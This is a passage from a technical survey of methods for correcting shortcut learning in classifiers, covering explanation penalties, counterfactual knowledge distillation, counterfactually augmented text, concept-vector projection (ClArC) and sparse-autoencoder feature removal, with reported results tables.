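Heo and colleagues therefore change the marked part itself during training, by up to a fixed amount κ, and train the student to answer correctly even under the worst change. In the example above, κ = 2 can turn a shortcut of 1 into −1, which exposes the student's reliance on it. With κ = 0.5, the lowest score is 0.56 and the student still answers correctly, so κ has to be large enough to move the marked part to values typical of the other class.

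Finding the worst change is hard when the marked region has many pixels. Sampling random changes instead takes less computation, but Heo and colleagues show how it can fail. In their example, D irrelevant features match the label exactly, and one relevant feature matches it with some noise. If the noise has a variance of 1/K, the trained student gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features but only 0.01 with 990. A gradient-guided search finds worse changes than random sampling, though without any guarantee. Another technique calculates a guaranteed bound, but it works well only for small networks. Combining changes of this kind with the gradient penalty gave the best results, cutting the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

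Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the largest gradient within a region around each training example. In the example above, the slope reaches −1.875 within 0.5 of either value, so the penalty is no longer zero. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for large networks, so they approximate it. They report an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and that masks for 20% of the training examples can be enough.

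### Other explanations in the penalty

The loss can use another explanation instead of the input gradient, as long as that explanation is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Right for Better Reasons* that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. They multiply the gradient by an influence function, which measures how the trained model would change if a training example changed slightly. This requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute.

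In 2020, Rieger and colleagues built a penalty on contextual decomposition, an existing explanation method. It works through the network layer by layer, splitting the output into a contribution from the marked region and a contribution from everything else. The loss penalises the marked region's contribution. Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network. Grad-CAM is quick, but it works only for networks with convolutional layers, and its maps are too coarse to separate a small shortcut from evidence next to it.

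These methods all penalise reliance on irrelevant parts. HINT (Selvaraju et al., 2019) instead rewards a match between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant parts. A student that attends to both the object and the shortcut can still receive much of the reward.

The two remaining VisFIS objectives also act on the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues define both using a map of absolute gradients, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. The invariance loss is the sum of the scores outside the object. The alignment loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the object's mask, so it is 0 when the scores are spread evenly over the object and are zero elsewhere.

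The scaling matters because a network can reduce the unscaled penalty of Ross and colleagues by shrinking all its gradients, including the useful ones. The network can reduce the invariance loss only by moving attention from the background to the object.

The two objectives can rank maps differently. Suppose an image has four pixels and the object covers the first two. A map with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 has an invariance loss of 0.3 and an alignment loss of 0.15. A map with its entire score on the first pixel has an invariance loss of 0 and an alignment loss of 0.29. The alignment loss is therefore lower for the first map, even though 30% of that map's score lies on the background. This ranking is a drawback when only part of the object matters, as with the cell layers in a follicle.

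### How the methods compare

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six of these methods on three datasets. Two were the digits and clothing pictures with grey squares in the corners. The third had about 21,000 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, in which some of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them. The skin lesion results in the table are for test photographs without patches. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs, and the last column gives the training time on the digits in seconds.

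| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 96 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 492 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 291 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 451 |
| Grad-CAM reward (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 286 |
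| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 178 |

Without the squares, an ordinary network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. The original gradient penalty reached both figures, and CAIPI, which trains on altered copies, came close in much less time. The newer explanations brought little benefit, apart from a difference of 0.3 points on the digits. However, Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its test accuracy, which a developer without shortcut-free test data cannot do. CAIPI has no penalty strength to tune, so the comparison favours the other methods.

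None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions, but Friedrich and colleagues point out that the explanations did improve. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the share of the shortcut region marked as important on Grad-CAM maps fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, which they take as a sign that the correction worked.

Their other figures cast doubt on that. They also tested the students on a set with the same malignant lesions but with benign lesions that had patches. The uncorrected student scored 93.0% there, 4.6 points more than on the set without patches. If the corrected students had stopped using the patches, this gap should have narrowed. It narrowed to 3.9 points with the Grad-CAM penalty but widened to 6.1 points with the gradient penalty. Some of the gap may come from differences between the benign lesions in the two sets, but there is no clear sign that the corrected students relied less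 on the patches.

On the digits, gradient maps no longer marked any of the squares after training with the gradient penalty, but LIME explanations still marked 32.1% of the squares' area, down from 59.8%. Each method most improved its own type of explanation. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a correction works reliably only on the type of explanation it was trained with, so a developer should check the result with a different type.

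They also tested feedback masks that covered only half of each square. With these masks, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. The gain from altered copies fell from 20.0 to 6.7 points, because half of the square remained visible in every copy and still revealed the label.

The contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy by 17.8 points even when the masks covered an arbitrary part of the picture, with neither the digit nor the square. Such masks should have made no difference. Correct masks raised accuracy by 18.2 points, so most of the gain did not come from the teacher's feedback. With the influence-function penalty, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points on average.

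In the main comparison, every training image had a mask, 60,000 for the digits and 60,000 for the clothing. When Friedrich and colleagues reduced the number, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the shortcut, while altered copies needed considerably more. One probable reason is that each copy contradicts the shortcut for a single image, while thousands of uncorrected images still support it.

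Finally, they trained networks for 50 rounds before applying any correction. The networks recovered with every method except the contextual decomposition and influence-function penalties. A developer can therefore often repair an existing network without starting again, at least if the shortcut is as simple as a grey square.

### Shortcuts that no mask can express

Every shortcut in the typology study occupied its own region of the image. A mask marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant, so it cannot stop a model from using an irrelevant property of relevant pixels.

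A colour cast over the whole picture is the simplest case. If the teacher masks only the background, the tint remains on the object, and the foreground-only pictures used in the sufficiency objective are tinted too. If the teacher masks everything, the penalty applies equally to the tint and the object's shape. Ross and colleagues note that such a mask just encourages small gradients everywhere. This can help a network in general, but it doesn't favour one rule over another.

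Position and size are just as hard to exclude with a mask. In the pictures of stars and moons described earlier, the pixels that show the shape also show where it is. A mask over the background of a follicle image leaves the follicle's outline, and therefore its size, visible. Similarly, in text, a mask can exclude a word but not the length of the document. Ross and colleagues add that masks are difficult to specify when single input features mean nothing to a person, as with the numbers in a word embedding.

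The idea behind CAIPI's copies still applies to some of these shortcuts, because a copy only has to change the shortcut and keep the label valid. A developer could give each copy a random tint or move the star to another corner. Someone must first identify the property, then write a program that changes only that property. This is difficult for the follicles, because stretching the picture of a primordial follicle also enlarges every cell in the layer around the egg, which could give the student a new shortcut.

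## Correcting the model with judged counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the student's own counterfactuals as training images. It can correct shortcuts that no mask can express, such as follicle size. Like CAIPI, it corrects the student with altered copies of its data, but a generative model makes the copies and nobody has to name the shortcut first. "Distillation" normally means training one network to imitate another, but here the student learns from the teacher's labels on the counterfactuals.

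### One round, step by step

1. Take an image with label y and choose a target class other than y. With two classes there is only one choice.
2. The explainer generates a counterfactual for the target class, and the teacher judges it.
3. A true counterfactual gets the target class as its label, while a false one keeps the label y.
4. The algorithm adds the labelled counterfactual to the training data.
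5. After working through the images, it retrains the student on the enlarged dataset.
6. It measures feedback accuracy, using counterfactuals of validation images, and starts the next round.

Each round needs new counterfactuals because the student has changed. For example, a student that no longer relies on size might now rely on the colour of the stain. After the last round, the developer keeps the version of the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

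False counterfactuals have a strong effect on training because the student is confidently wrong about them. Bender and colleagues (2023) chose a confidence of 0.8, which leaves the original class with a probability of 0.2. If the original class is still right, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. For a true counterfactual, the student already gives the right answer, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. An ordinary training image that the student classifies correctly with 99% confidence has a cross-entropy of only 0.01.

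Delzer and Bender shortened the procedure to a single round because they expected little benefit from more. They retrained only the network's last layer, for up to 20 passes through the data.

### Which counterfactuals to add

The published descriptions differ on which counterfactuals step 4 adds to the training data. The 2023 version of CFKD adds both true and false counterfactuals. The pseudocode for the 2025 version adds only the false ones, but Bender and colleagues write in the text that both kinds are added. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* adds both kinds, while Delzer and Bender add only the false ones. They explain that true counterfactuals usually fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would worsen the imbalance.

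An invented dataset of 1,000 follicles shows when this is right. It has 480 small primordial, 480 big growing, 20 big primordial and 20 small growing follicles. The explainer makes one counterfactual for each of the 960 images in the two groups of 480, and 70% of these counterfactuals are false because they change only the follicle's size. An enlarged small primordial follicle joins the big primordial group, and a shrunken big growing follicle joins the small growing group. Each group of 20 therefore gains 0.7 × 480 = 336 images.

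The other 144 counterfactuals from each large group are true. They might change both the cell layers and the size, or only the layers.

| Images added | Small primordial | Big growing | Big primordial | Small growing | Images where size matches class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 480 | 20 | 20 | 96% |
| False only | 480 | 480 | 356 | 356 | 57% |
| False and true (true ones change layers and size) | 624 | 624 | 356 | 356 | 64% |
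| False and true (true ones change only layers) | 480 | 480 | 500 | 500 | 49% |

The third row fits Delzer and Bender's explanation. A small primordial follicle that gains both a second layer and a larger size becomes a big growing one, which the dataset doesn't need. But in the last row, the true counterfactuals help. A small primordial follicle that gains only a second layer becomes a small growing one, so discarding it wastes a useful image. Such images are probably uncommon in the first round, because the prediction of a student that relies heavily on size rarely changes when only the layers change. They should become more common as the student improves. None of these papers compares the two versions on the same data, so it isn't clear how much the choice matters in practice.

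Balancing the groups exactly would take 460 false counterfactuals for each small group, or 920 in total. If 70% of the counterfactuals are false, the explainer has to make about 1,315, or 1.4 for each image in the large groups.

Adding too many false counterfactuals could reverse the shortcut. With four per image, each small group would grow to 1,940 images, and a big follicle in the training set would usually be primordial. SCE's diversity step makes this less likely. Later rounds also stop adding these counterfactuals once the student no longer relies on size, because it then no longer produces counterfactuals that change only the size.

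### When the small groups are empty

Without the 40 exceptions, a method that gives more weight to exceptions would have no examples to upweight. CFKD could still enlarge any of the 480 small primordial follicles, because it starts from the groups with many examples.

The generator and the teacher supply the missing information. The generator has to produce a big follicle with a single layer of cells, a combination absent from its training data. It can do this if it has learned to vary size and layers separately. The teacher then gives the image a label that contradicts the size rule, which no label in the original data did.

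The generator doesn't need balanced data for this. In 2023, Bender and colleagues trained their generator on the same biased portraits as the student, including sets in which the shortcut held for every portrait. Delzer and Bender also trained their own on the student's data.

### The first experiments

The portrait experiments of 2023 covered all three shortcuts: tag opacity, brightness and colour. For each one, Bender and colleagues made several training sets of 16,000 portraits, half of them of blond people, and varied how often the shortcut matched the hair colour. The more often they matched, the worse the uncorrected student did on test portraits without the correlation.

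They then ran CFKD with the oracle as teacher. Each round used 500 randomly chosen images, with up to five rounds for most training sets and up to 12 when the match was perfect. Correction clearly improved the student for all three shortcuts and also changed the counterfactuals. Before correction, the explainer turned a blond person "not blond" by removing the copyright tag, but afterwards it did so by changing the hair.

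This improvement did not require balanced groups. Twelve rounds of 500 give at most 6,000 counterfactuals. Even if all of them had gone into the two empty groups, those groups would have had about 3,000 images each, compared with 8,000 in each of the others. The shortcut would still have matched the class in 73% of the training images.

A second test used real tissue from colorectal cancer patients. The student had to distinguish muscle from cancer-associated stroma, a supporting tissue. Bender and colleagues chose training images in which the strength of the common stain haematoxylin was strongly correlated with the class. After correction, the student did better on test images without this correlation. The correction therefore reduced the harm from the stain, but the student may not have learned the right evidence, because Bender and colleagues left open whether its new strategy made medical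 sense.

The follicle network's counterfactuals also changed after the three rounds that the researchers themselves judged. When turning a growing follicle into a primordial one, the explainer now tried to remove granulosa cells instead of only changing the follicle's size. This suggests a better strategy, but the evidence is only a few example images. In the 2025 paper, a follicle network's average group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

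### Sample size, correlation and base model

The two papers measure the strength of the shortcut on different scales. The 2023 paper gives the share of images in which shortcut and class match, so 50% means no relationship. The 2025 paper gives a correlation, so 0 means no relationship. When both classes and both values of the shortcut are equally common, the conversion is

share = (1 + correlation) / 2

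A correlation of 0.96 means that the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images. Delzer and Bender confirm this, because they describe their groups as 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data and report the same scores as the 2025 paper. Reading 0.96 as the share of matching images would give 40 exceptions per 1,000 images instead of the actual 20.

In 2025, Bender and colleagues varied the number of images in the Square dataset and the smiling portraits with a watermark, keeping the correlation at 0.96. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images and improved with more. The uncorrected student did badly with few images. It partly caught up as the number grew, but stayed below the corrected student. One likely reason it caught up is that a larger dataset contains more exceptions to the correlation. At 0.96, 10,000 images would include 200 exceptions.

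They also varied the correlation while keeping the number of images at 1,000. As the correlation rose, the uncorrected student's accuracy fell sharply, while the corrected student's accuracy hardly changed on Square and was fairly stable on the portraits. CFKD still worked at a correlation of 1, when two of the groups contained no images.

The benefit was much smaller for students built on UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. Bender and colleagues tested one student that trained only a final layer on top of a fixed UNI, and another that also fine-tuned UNI. The table gives average group accuracy on the tissue images from two hospitals, with 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96.

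| Student | Before | After CFKD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 55.3% | 78.7% | 23.4 points |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 70.6% | 2.7 points |
| UNI, fixed | 70.6% | 75.2% | 4.6 points |

Both UNI students scored well above ResNet-18, a small standard network, before correction but below it afterwards. Broad training made the students less dependent on the hospital's colours but did not remove that dependence. Fine-tuning on biased images may have strengthened the shortcut, which would explain why the fine-tuned student started lower than the fixed one. Each result is a single figure from one dataset, so the ranking after correction may not hold elsewhere.

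### Rare classes

A shortcut can also arise by chance when a class has few examples. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* illustrates this with an irrelevant feature present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of the rare class is 2^(1−n). For 10 examples this is about 0.2%, so among 1,000 such features about two would match by chance. Examples of the common class can show that the match is a coincidence, unless the feature is rare in that class too, as a copyright tag might be.

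The experiments used 100 or 200 images of the rare class and up to 30 times as many of the common class. The starting student had already been trained with both classes sampled equally often. CFKD then explained 1,000 images. The teacher was an oracle trained on better data. The table gives F1 scores for the most imbalanced datasets.

| Task | Rare-class images | Balanced training | With CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
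| Smiling | 100 | 81.3 | 88.4 |
| Smiling | 200 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Male or female | 100 | 82.2 | 87.0 |
| Male or female | 200 | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| Cancer in tissue | 100 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Cancer in tissue | 200 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

CFKD added between 4.7 and 7.1 F1 points with 100 rare images, but at most 1.4 with 200. This fits the theory, since chance shortcuts should become less common as the rare class grows. One would also expect this pattern if the oracle simply passed on what it had learned from its larger dataset. Nobody had labels for the chance shortcuts, so the F1 scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

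### Counterfactuals written by people

People can also write the counterfactuals. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, and told them to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker, for example, changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

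Rewritten reviews also break the correlation between the shortcut and the label, but they do so by changing the label and keeping the shortcut, while a false counterfactual does the opposite. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was associated with negative opinions. Editors had no reason to remove it when they made a review positive, so once the original and rewritten reviews were combined, the word no longer indicated the opinion. In the follicle example, the equivalent is adding a layer of cells without changing the follicle's size.

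The table shows accuracy on original and rewritten test reviews for a simple linear classifier and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training data | Linear, original | Linear, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| About 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,707 original reviews and their rewritten versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

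With the same number of reviews, the mixed training set lowered the linear classifier's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points and raised it on rewritten ones by 33 points. BERT, which relied less on shortcuts to begin with, gained 9 points on rewritten reviews. The rewritten test reviews came from the same editing process as the training ones, so some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits. Results on other sources are therefore more convincing. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, and the mixed training set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

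In pilot studies, each rewrite took about five minutes. At that rate, the 1,707 training reviews took roughly 142 hours to edit. Judging the same number of ready-made counterfactuals at 18 seconds each would take about 8.5 hours. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 in total, which also covered a second dataset of sentence pairs.

Editors don't need to see a student's explanations. Their rewrites can break the label's correlation with anything they leave unchanged, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed, while CFKD corrects only the shortcuts that its explainer finds. But if editors leave a relevant feature unchanged, its correlation with the label breaks too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this case mathematically and describes it as common when workers rely on simple patterns. Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that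 editors make different choices. When two people rewrote the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews.

Language models can write the counterfactuals instead of people. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger edits than the usual minimal ones to get more natural and varied text. In some settings, the generated reviews improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-written counterfactuals did. But a larger edit can also change features irrelevant to the sentiment, so each rewritten text may do less to help the classifier separate those features from the sentiment.

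### Limits

CFKD's success depends on its generator, as the comparison of explainers showed, and a failure can be hard to diagnose. After correction failed on one version of the hospital data, Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals. The images looked realistic, and some changed cell structure while others changed colour, much as expected. Delzer and Bender lacked expert knowledge of tissue, so they could not tell what was wrong or which setting to adjust. Generating the images also took too much computing time for them to try many settings.

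The computation required grows with the number of classes. Each image has one possible target class when there are two classes, but eight when there are nine, as in the full colorectal collection. Generating four counterfactuals per target for 1,000 images would then produce 32,000 counterfactuals instead of 4,000. At the speed Bender and Morik measured for SCE, generating all 32,000 would take about 18 days on one processor. A developer could generate counterfactuals only for pairs of classes that the student is likely to confuse, but might then miss a shortcut between two other classes.

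All the CFKD tests described here used images and two classes, and most planted or strengthened a single known shortcut. Delzer and Bender expect the method to handle several shortcuts at once, because SCE searches for a different change each time, but they did not test this. Bender and colleagues expect CFKD to extend to other types of data. The rewritten reviews show that counterfactual training data can help with text, although the editors did not base their changes on any particular student's mistakes.

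## Correcting the model's internal representations

Masks and counterfactuals both correct the student through its inputs. A developer can instead edit the representations in the student's hidden layers. This can help with a shortcut such as a colour cast, which shares its pixels with the object but may have its own direction in those layers. Some of these edits need no retraining, but most require a teacher to name the unwanted concept first.

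### Finding a concept's direction

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations. The layers up to and including a chosen layer act as a feature extractor, and the layers after it, the head, compute the class scores from its activations. A concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a direction in a layer's activations that separates examples with a concept from those without it. To find it, a developer trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.

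The student's sensitivity to the concept is ∇f(a)·v, where v is the vector and f(a) is the class score that the head computes from the activations a. This is how fast the score changes as the activations move along v.

Delzer and Bender explain that both sets of examples should normally come from the same class. If most of the portraits with a bold watermark show smiling people, a vector computed from all the portraits will point partly towards smiling, and removing it will also damage the correct strategy. At least one class must therefore include examples both with and without the shortcut. The 155 big and 776 small primordial follicles would meet this condition for follicle size. Someone still has to label them by size or use SpRAy's clusters, which contain errors.

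The weights of a linear classifier can point in a different direction from the one in which the concept shifts the activations. For example, a shortcut might raise the activation of one neuron by 1 and leave a second neuron unchanged, while both neurons share the same background noise. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise, so the best classifier has weights of (1, −1), although the shortcut moves the activations only along (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues proposed a pattern CAV, which is the covariance between the activations and the shortcut label, divided by the label's variance. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the mean activation with the shortcut minus the mean without it, which gives (1, 0) in this example.

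In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added objects to images and compared both kinds of vector with the resulting change in activations. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For vectors computed from matched pairs of images with and without a green box, in computer-generated pictures of birds, the pattern CAV had a similarity of 0.82 with the actual change, and the classifier's weights had a similarity of 0.10. For a light reflection in photographs of skin, also using matched pairs, the similarities were 0.62 and 0.34. When the pattern CAVs were computed from ordinary dataset images, their similarities fell to 0.56 for the box and 0.47 for the reflection, so a developer who cannot make matched pairs can expect only a rough estimate.

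### Projection and the gradient penalty

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use such a vector to correct the student. Anders and colleagues introduced a projective version, P-ClArC, in 2022. It inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here v has length 1 and z is the mean activation of examples without the shortcut. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an input's activations a lie from z along v. Subtracting that distance along v gives every input the same component along v as z and does not change the activations in directions perpendicular to v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.5), activations of (3, 0.7) become (0.2, 0.7).

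The student may need fine-tuning after the projection, depending on the data. Delzer and Bender describe a case in which only one class has the shortcut, such as a watermark. Projection makes every image resemble one without a watermark, and the student can already classify those, so it needs no further training. If the shortcut is follicle size, both classes include small and large follicles. If the projection gives every follicle the average component for small ones, a student that relies on size may lean towards "primordial" until its later layers adapt. The developer should fine-tune only the layers after the projection, because earlier layers could learn to encode the shortcut in a new direction.

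An augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the shortcut to every example instead of removing it. The formula is the same, but z is the mean activation of examples that have the shortcut. Fine-tuning is essential, because without it the student would assign almost everything to the class associated with the shortcut. When the shortcut is a feature such as size or gender, neither value counts as "absent", so the choice between the two versions is arbitrary.

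Dreyer and colleagues (2024) left the activations unchanged and added a penalty to the training objective. Their method, RR-ClArC, minimises

L = cross-entropy + λ(∇ₐ[m·f(a)]·v)²

In this formula, f(a) lists the scores for all the classes, and m lists one weight per class. The squared term is the student's sensitivity to the concept. The penalty resembles the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues but applies to one direction in a hidden layer, so the teacher doesn't have to mark pixels. Setting a class's weight in m to zero exempts its score from the correction, which is useful when a shortcut for one class is real evidence for another. Dreyer and colleagues found that random weights of −1 and 1 made the penalty work better.

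### Damage to useful features

Suppose the shortcut lies along v = (1, 0) and a useful feature lies along u = (0.6, 0.8). An input with strength s of the useful feature has activations a = su, and the head computes its score as u·a = (0.36 + 0.64)s = s. After projection, the first activation is constant, so the useful feature contributes only 0.64s. Projection therefore removes 36% of the useful feature's effect, which is the square of the cosine similarity between the two directions.

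Training the head can repair this. Weights of (0, 1.25) remove the shortcut's effect and restore the useful feature's full effect, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The gradient penalty also favours such weights, while the cross-entropy term penalises classification errors. But the larger weight also amplifies any noise in the second neuron. If the useful feature lies entirely along v, no weights can keep it while removing the shortcut's effect, so the penalty suppresses both if it is strong and leaves both in use if it is weak.

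Bareeva and colleagues found this overlap in real networks. In their skin photographs, pale skin and white patches also strongly activated the vector for reflections. If the vector represented only reflections, images without them would all have about the same component along it. In a set of bird pictures with ten classes, they inserted up to ten kinds of background object into half the training images of one class. Suppressing the directions for all ten objects in a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on images without the objects from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing.

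Their remedy, R-ClArC, applies the projection only when it seems necessary. The network first classifies the image normally. If the image meets a chosen condition, the network repeats the later part of the calculation with the relevant directions suppressed. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the shortcut, or that a separate classifier detected the shortcut in the image. A developer can also require both, or let an expert decide for each image.

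The table shows results for skin photographs. The first figure in each cell is the percentage accuracy on images without the known shortcuts. The second is the percentage accuracy when every test image has an added reflection.

| When the projection applies | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
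| Associated class predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Shortcut detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both conditions | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Conditional suppression prevented most of the damage to images without shortcuts. But with both conditions, it hardly helped ResNet-18 on images with reflections, and it helped VGG-16 much less than constant suppression did. Bareeva and colleagues point out that an inaccurate condition can leave the correction switched off when it is needed. Checking only the predicted class did better on images with reflections for all three networks, but lost up to 6.7 points on the other images.

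The condition also does not protect useful features in the images that are corrected. In the ten-class bird test, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the background objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5% with both conditions. The student may have lost a shortcut that gave the right answer on those images, or the projection may have removed valid evidence.

### Removing features from a language-model classifier

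A CAV requires someone to name the concept in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduce SHIFT, a method that instead breaks a language model's activations into many features and has a person judge which ones are irrelevant.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while a dictionary feature is more likely to have one recognisable meaning. The dictionaries in this study had 64 times as many features as each list had activations. Training them required no labels for gender or any other concept.

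The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. It was a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

1. An algorithm estimated how much the classifier's output on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero. It kept the 67 features with large effects.
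2. The researchers read the texts that most activated each feature and the words whose probability it affected most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column shows how often the answer matched what gender alone would predict, so 50% is ideal.

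| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

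With further training, the corrected classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, and less than three points behind on the worst group. The extra training did not restore the reliance on gender, although gender still predicted every training label. When people chose what to correct, the classifier was also as accurate overall as when an automatic method chose using gender labels from the balanced data, and it was 13 points more accurate on the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not test human judgement on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

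These are strong results for a worst-case shortcut, but they come from one task and a very small model. The people who judged the features had designed the task around gender, so the experiment does not show whether someone unaware of the shortcut would have removed the same features. The method also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In this study, its reconstructions missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a person cannot inspect a shortcut encoded in the missing part.

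### A language model as the judge of features

A person can read 67 features, but not the features of every autoencoder that researchers want to compare. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. The model received the five passages that most activated each feature and the five words it most promoted, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4.

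The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the judge's instructions where it disagreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is moderate agreement, and the figures may be too high if they were measured on the same examples used to improve the instructions. The judge tended to miss real relations and rate them 0. Missing a relation to profession is a serious mistake because the procedure removes influential features that the judge considers unrelated to the task.

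They scored each autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement the removal achieved:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended task − accuracy before)

On this scale, the human judgements in the table above would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before further training.

Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter made fairly little difference to which autoencoders did well. That justifies leaving it out of a quick comparison of autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the language model's individual judgements were right. The main alternative that doesn't use a language model selects features by their effect on a second classifier trained to predict gender, so it works only if the shortcut is already known and labelled.

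Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the procedure into a benchmark test called Spurious Correlation Removal. The test needs only the autoencoder and stored activations, and the main results come from removing 20 features. The researchers applied this test and seven other measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, scored best at removing shortcuts but were slightly worse at reconstruction. More accurate reconstruction therefore does not necessarily make an autoencoder better for correcting a classifier. Simpler baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

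The benchmark also measures a fault called feature absorption, which could leave part of a shortcut in place after ablation. For example, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest, because more specific features respond to those words instead. If a gender feature has similar gaps, setting it to zero leaves gender information in the more specific features.

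In 2026, researchers were still using Spurious Correlation Removal to compare autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method improved the score at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once. But such comparisons have a weak basis. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of SAEBench's measures, notes that Spurious Correlation Removal uses only two datasets. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider current benchmarks based on language models too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones, and propose synthetic data with known features instead. All three papers are about the quality of autoencoders, and none adds to the evidence that human-judged ablation can repair a classifier in practical use.

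### Pruning what accepted examples do not use

The corrections described so far all start when a teacher rejects something. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a case where the teacher has accepted the student's explanations only because the available images don't contain the shortcut the student has learned. For example, a network that recognises horses partly by a copyright tag can give sound explanations for photographs without tags and still mistake a cat with a tag for a horse.

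Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM) keeps what the network uses on the accepted examples and weakens everything else. In a simplified form, it replaces each connection's old weight w₀ with the weight w that minimises

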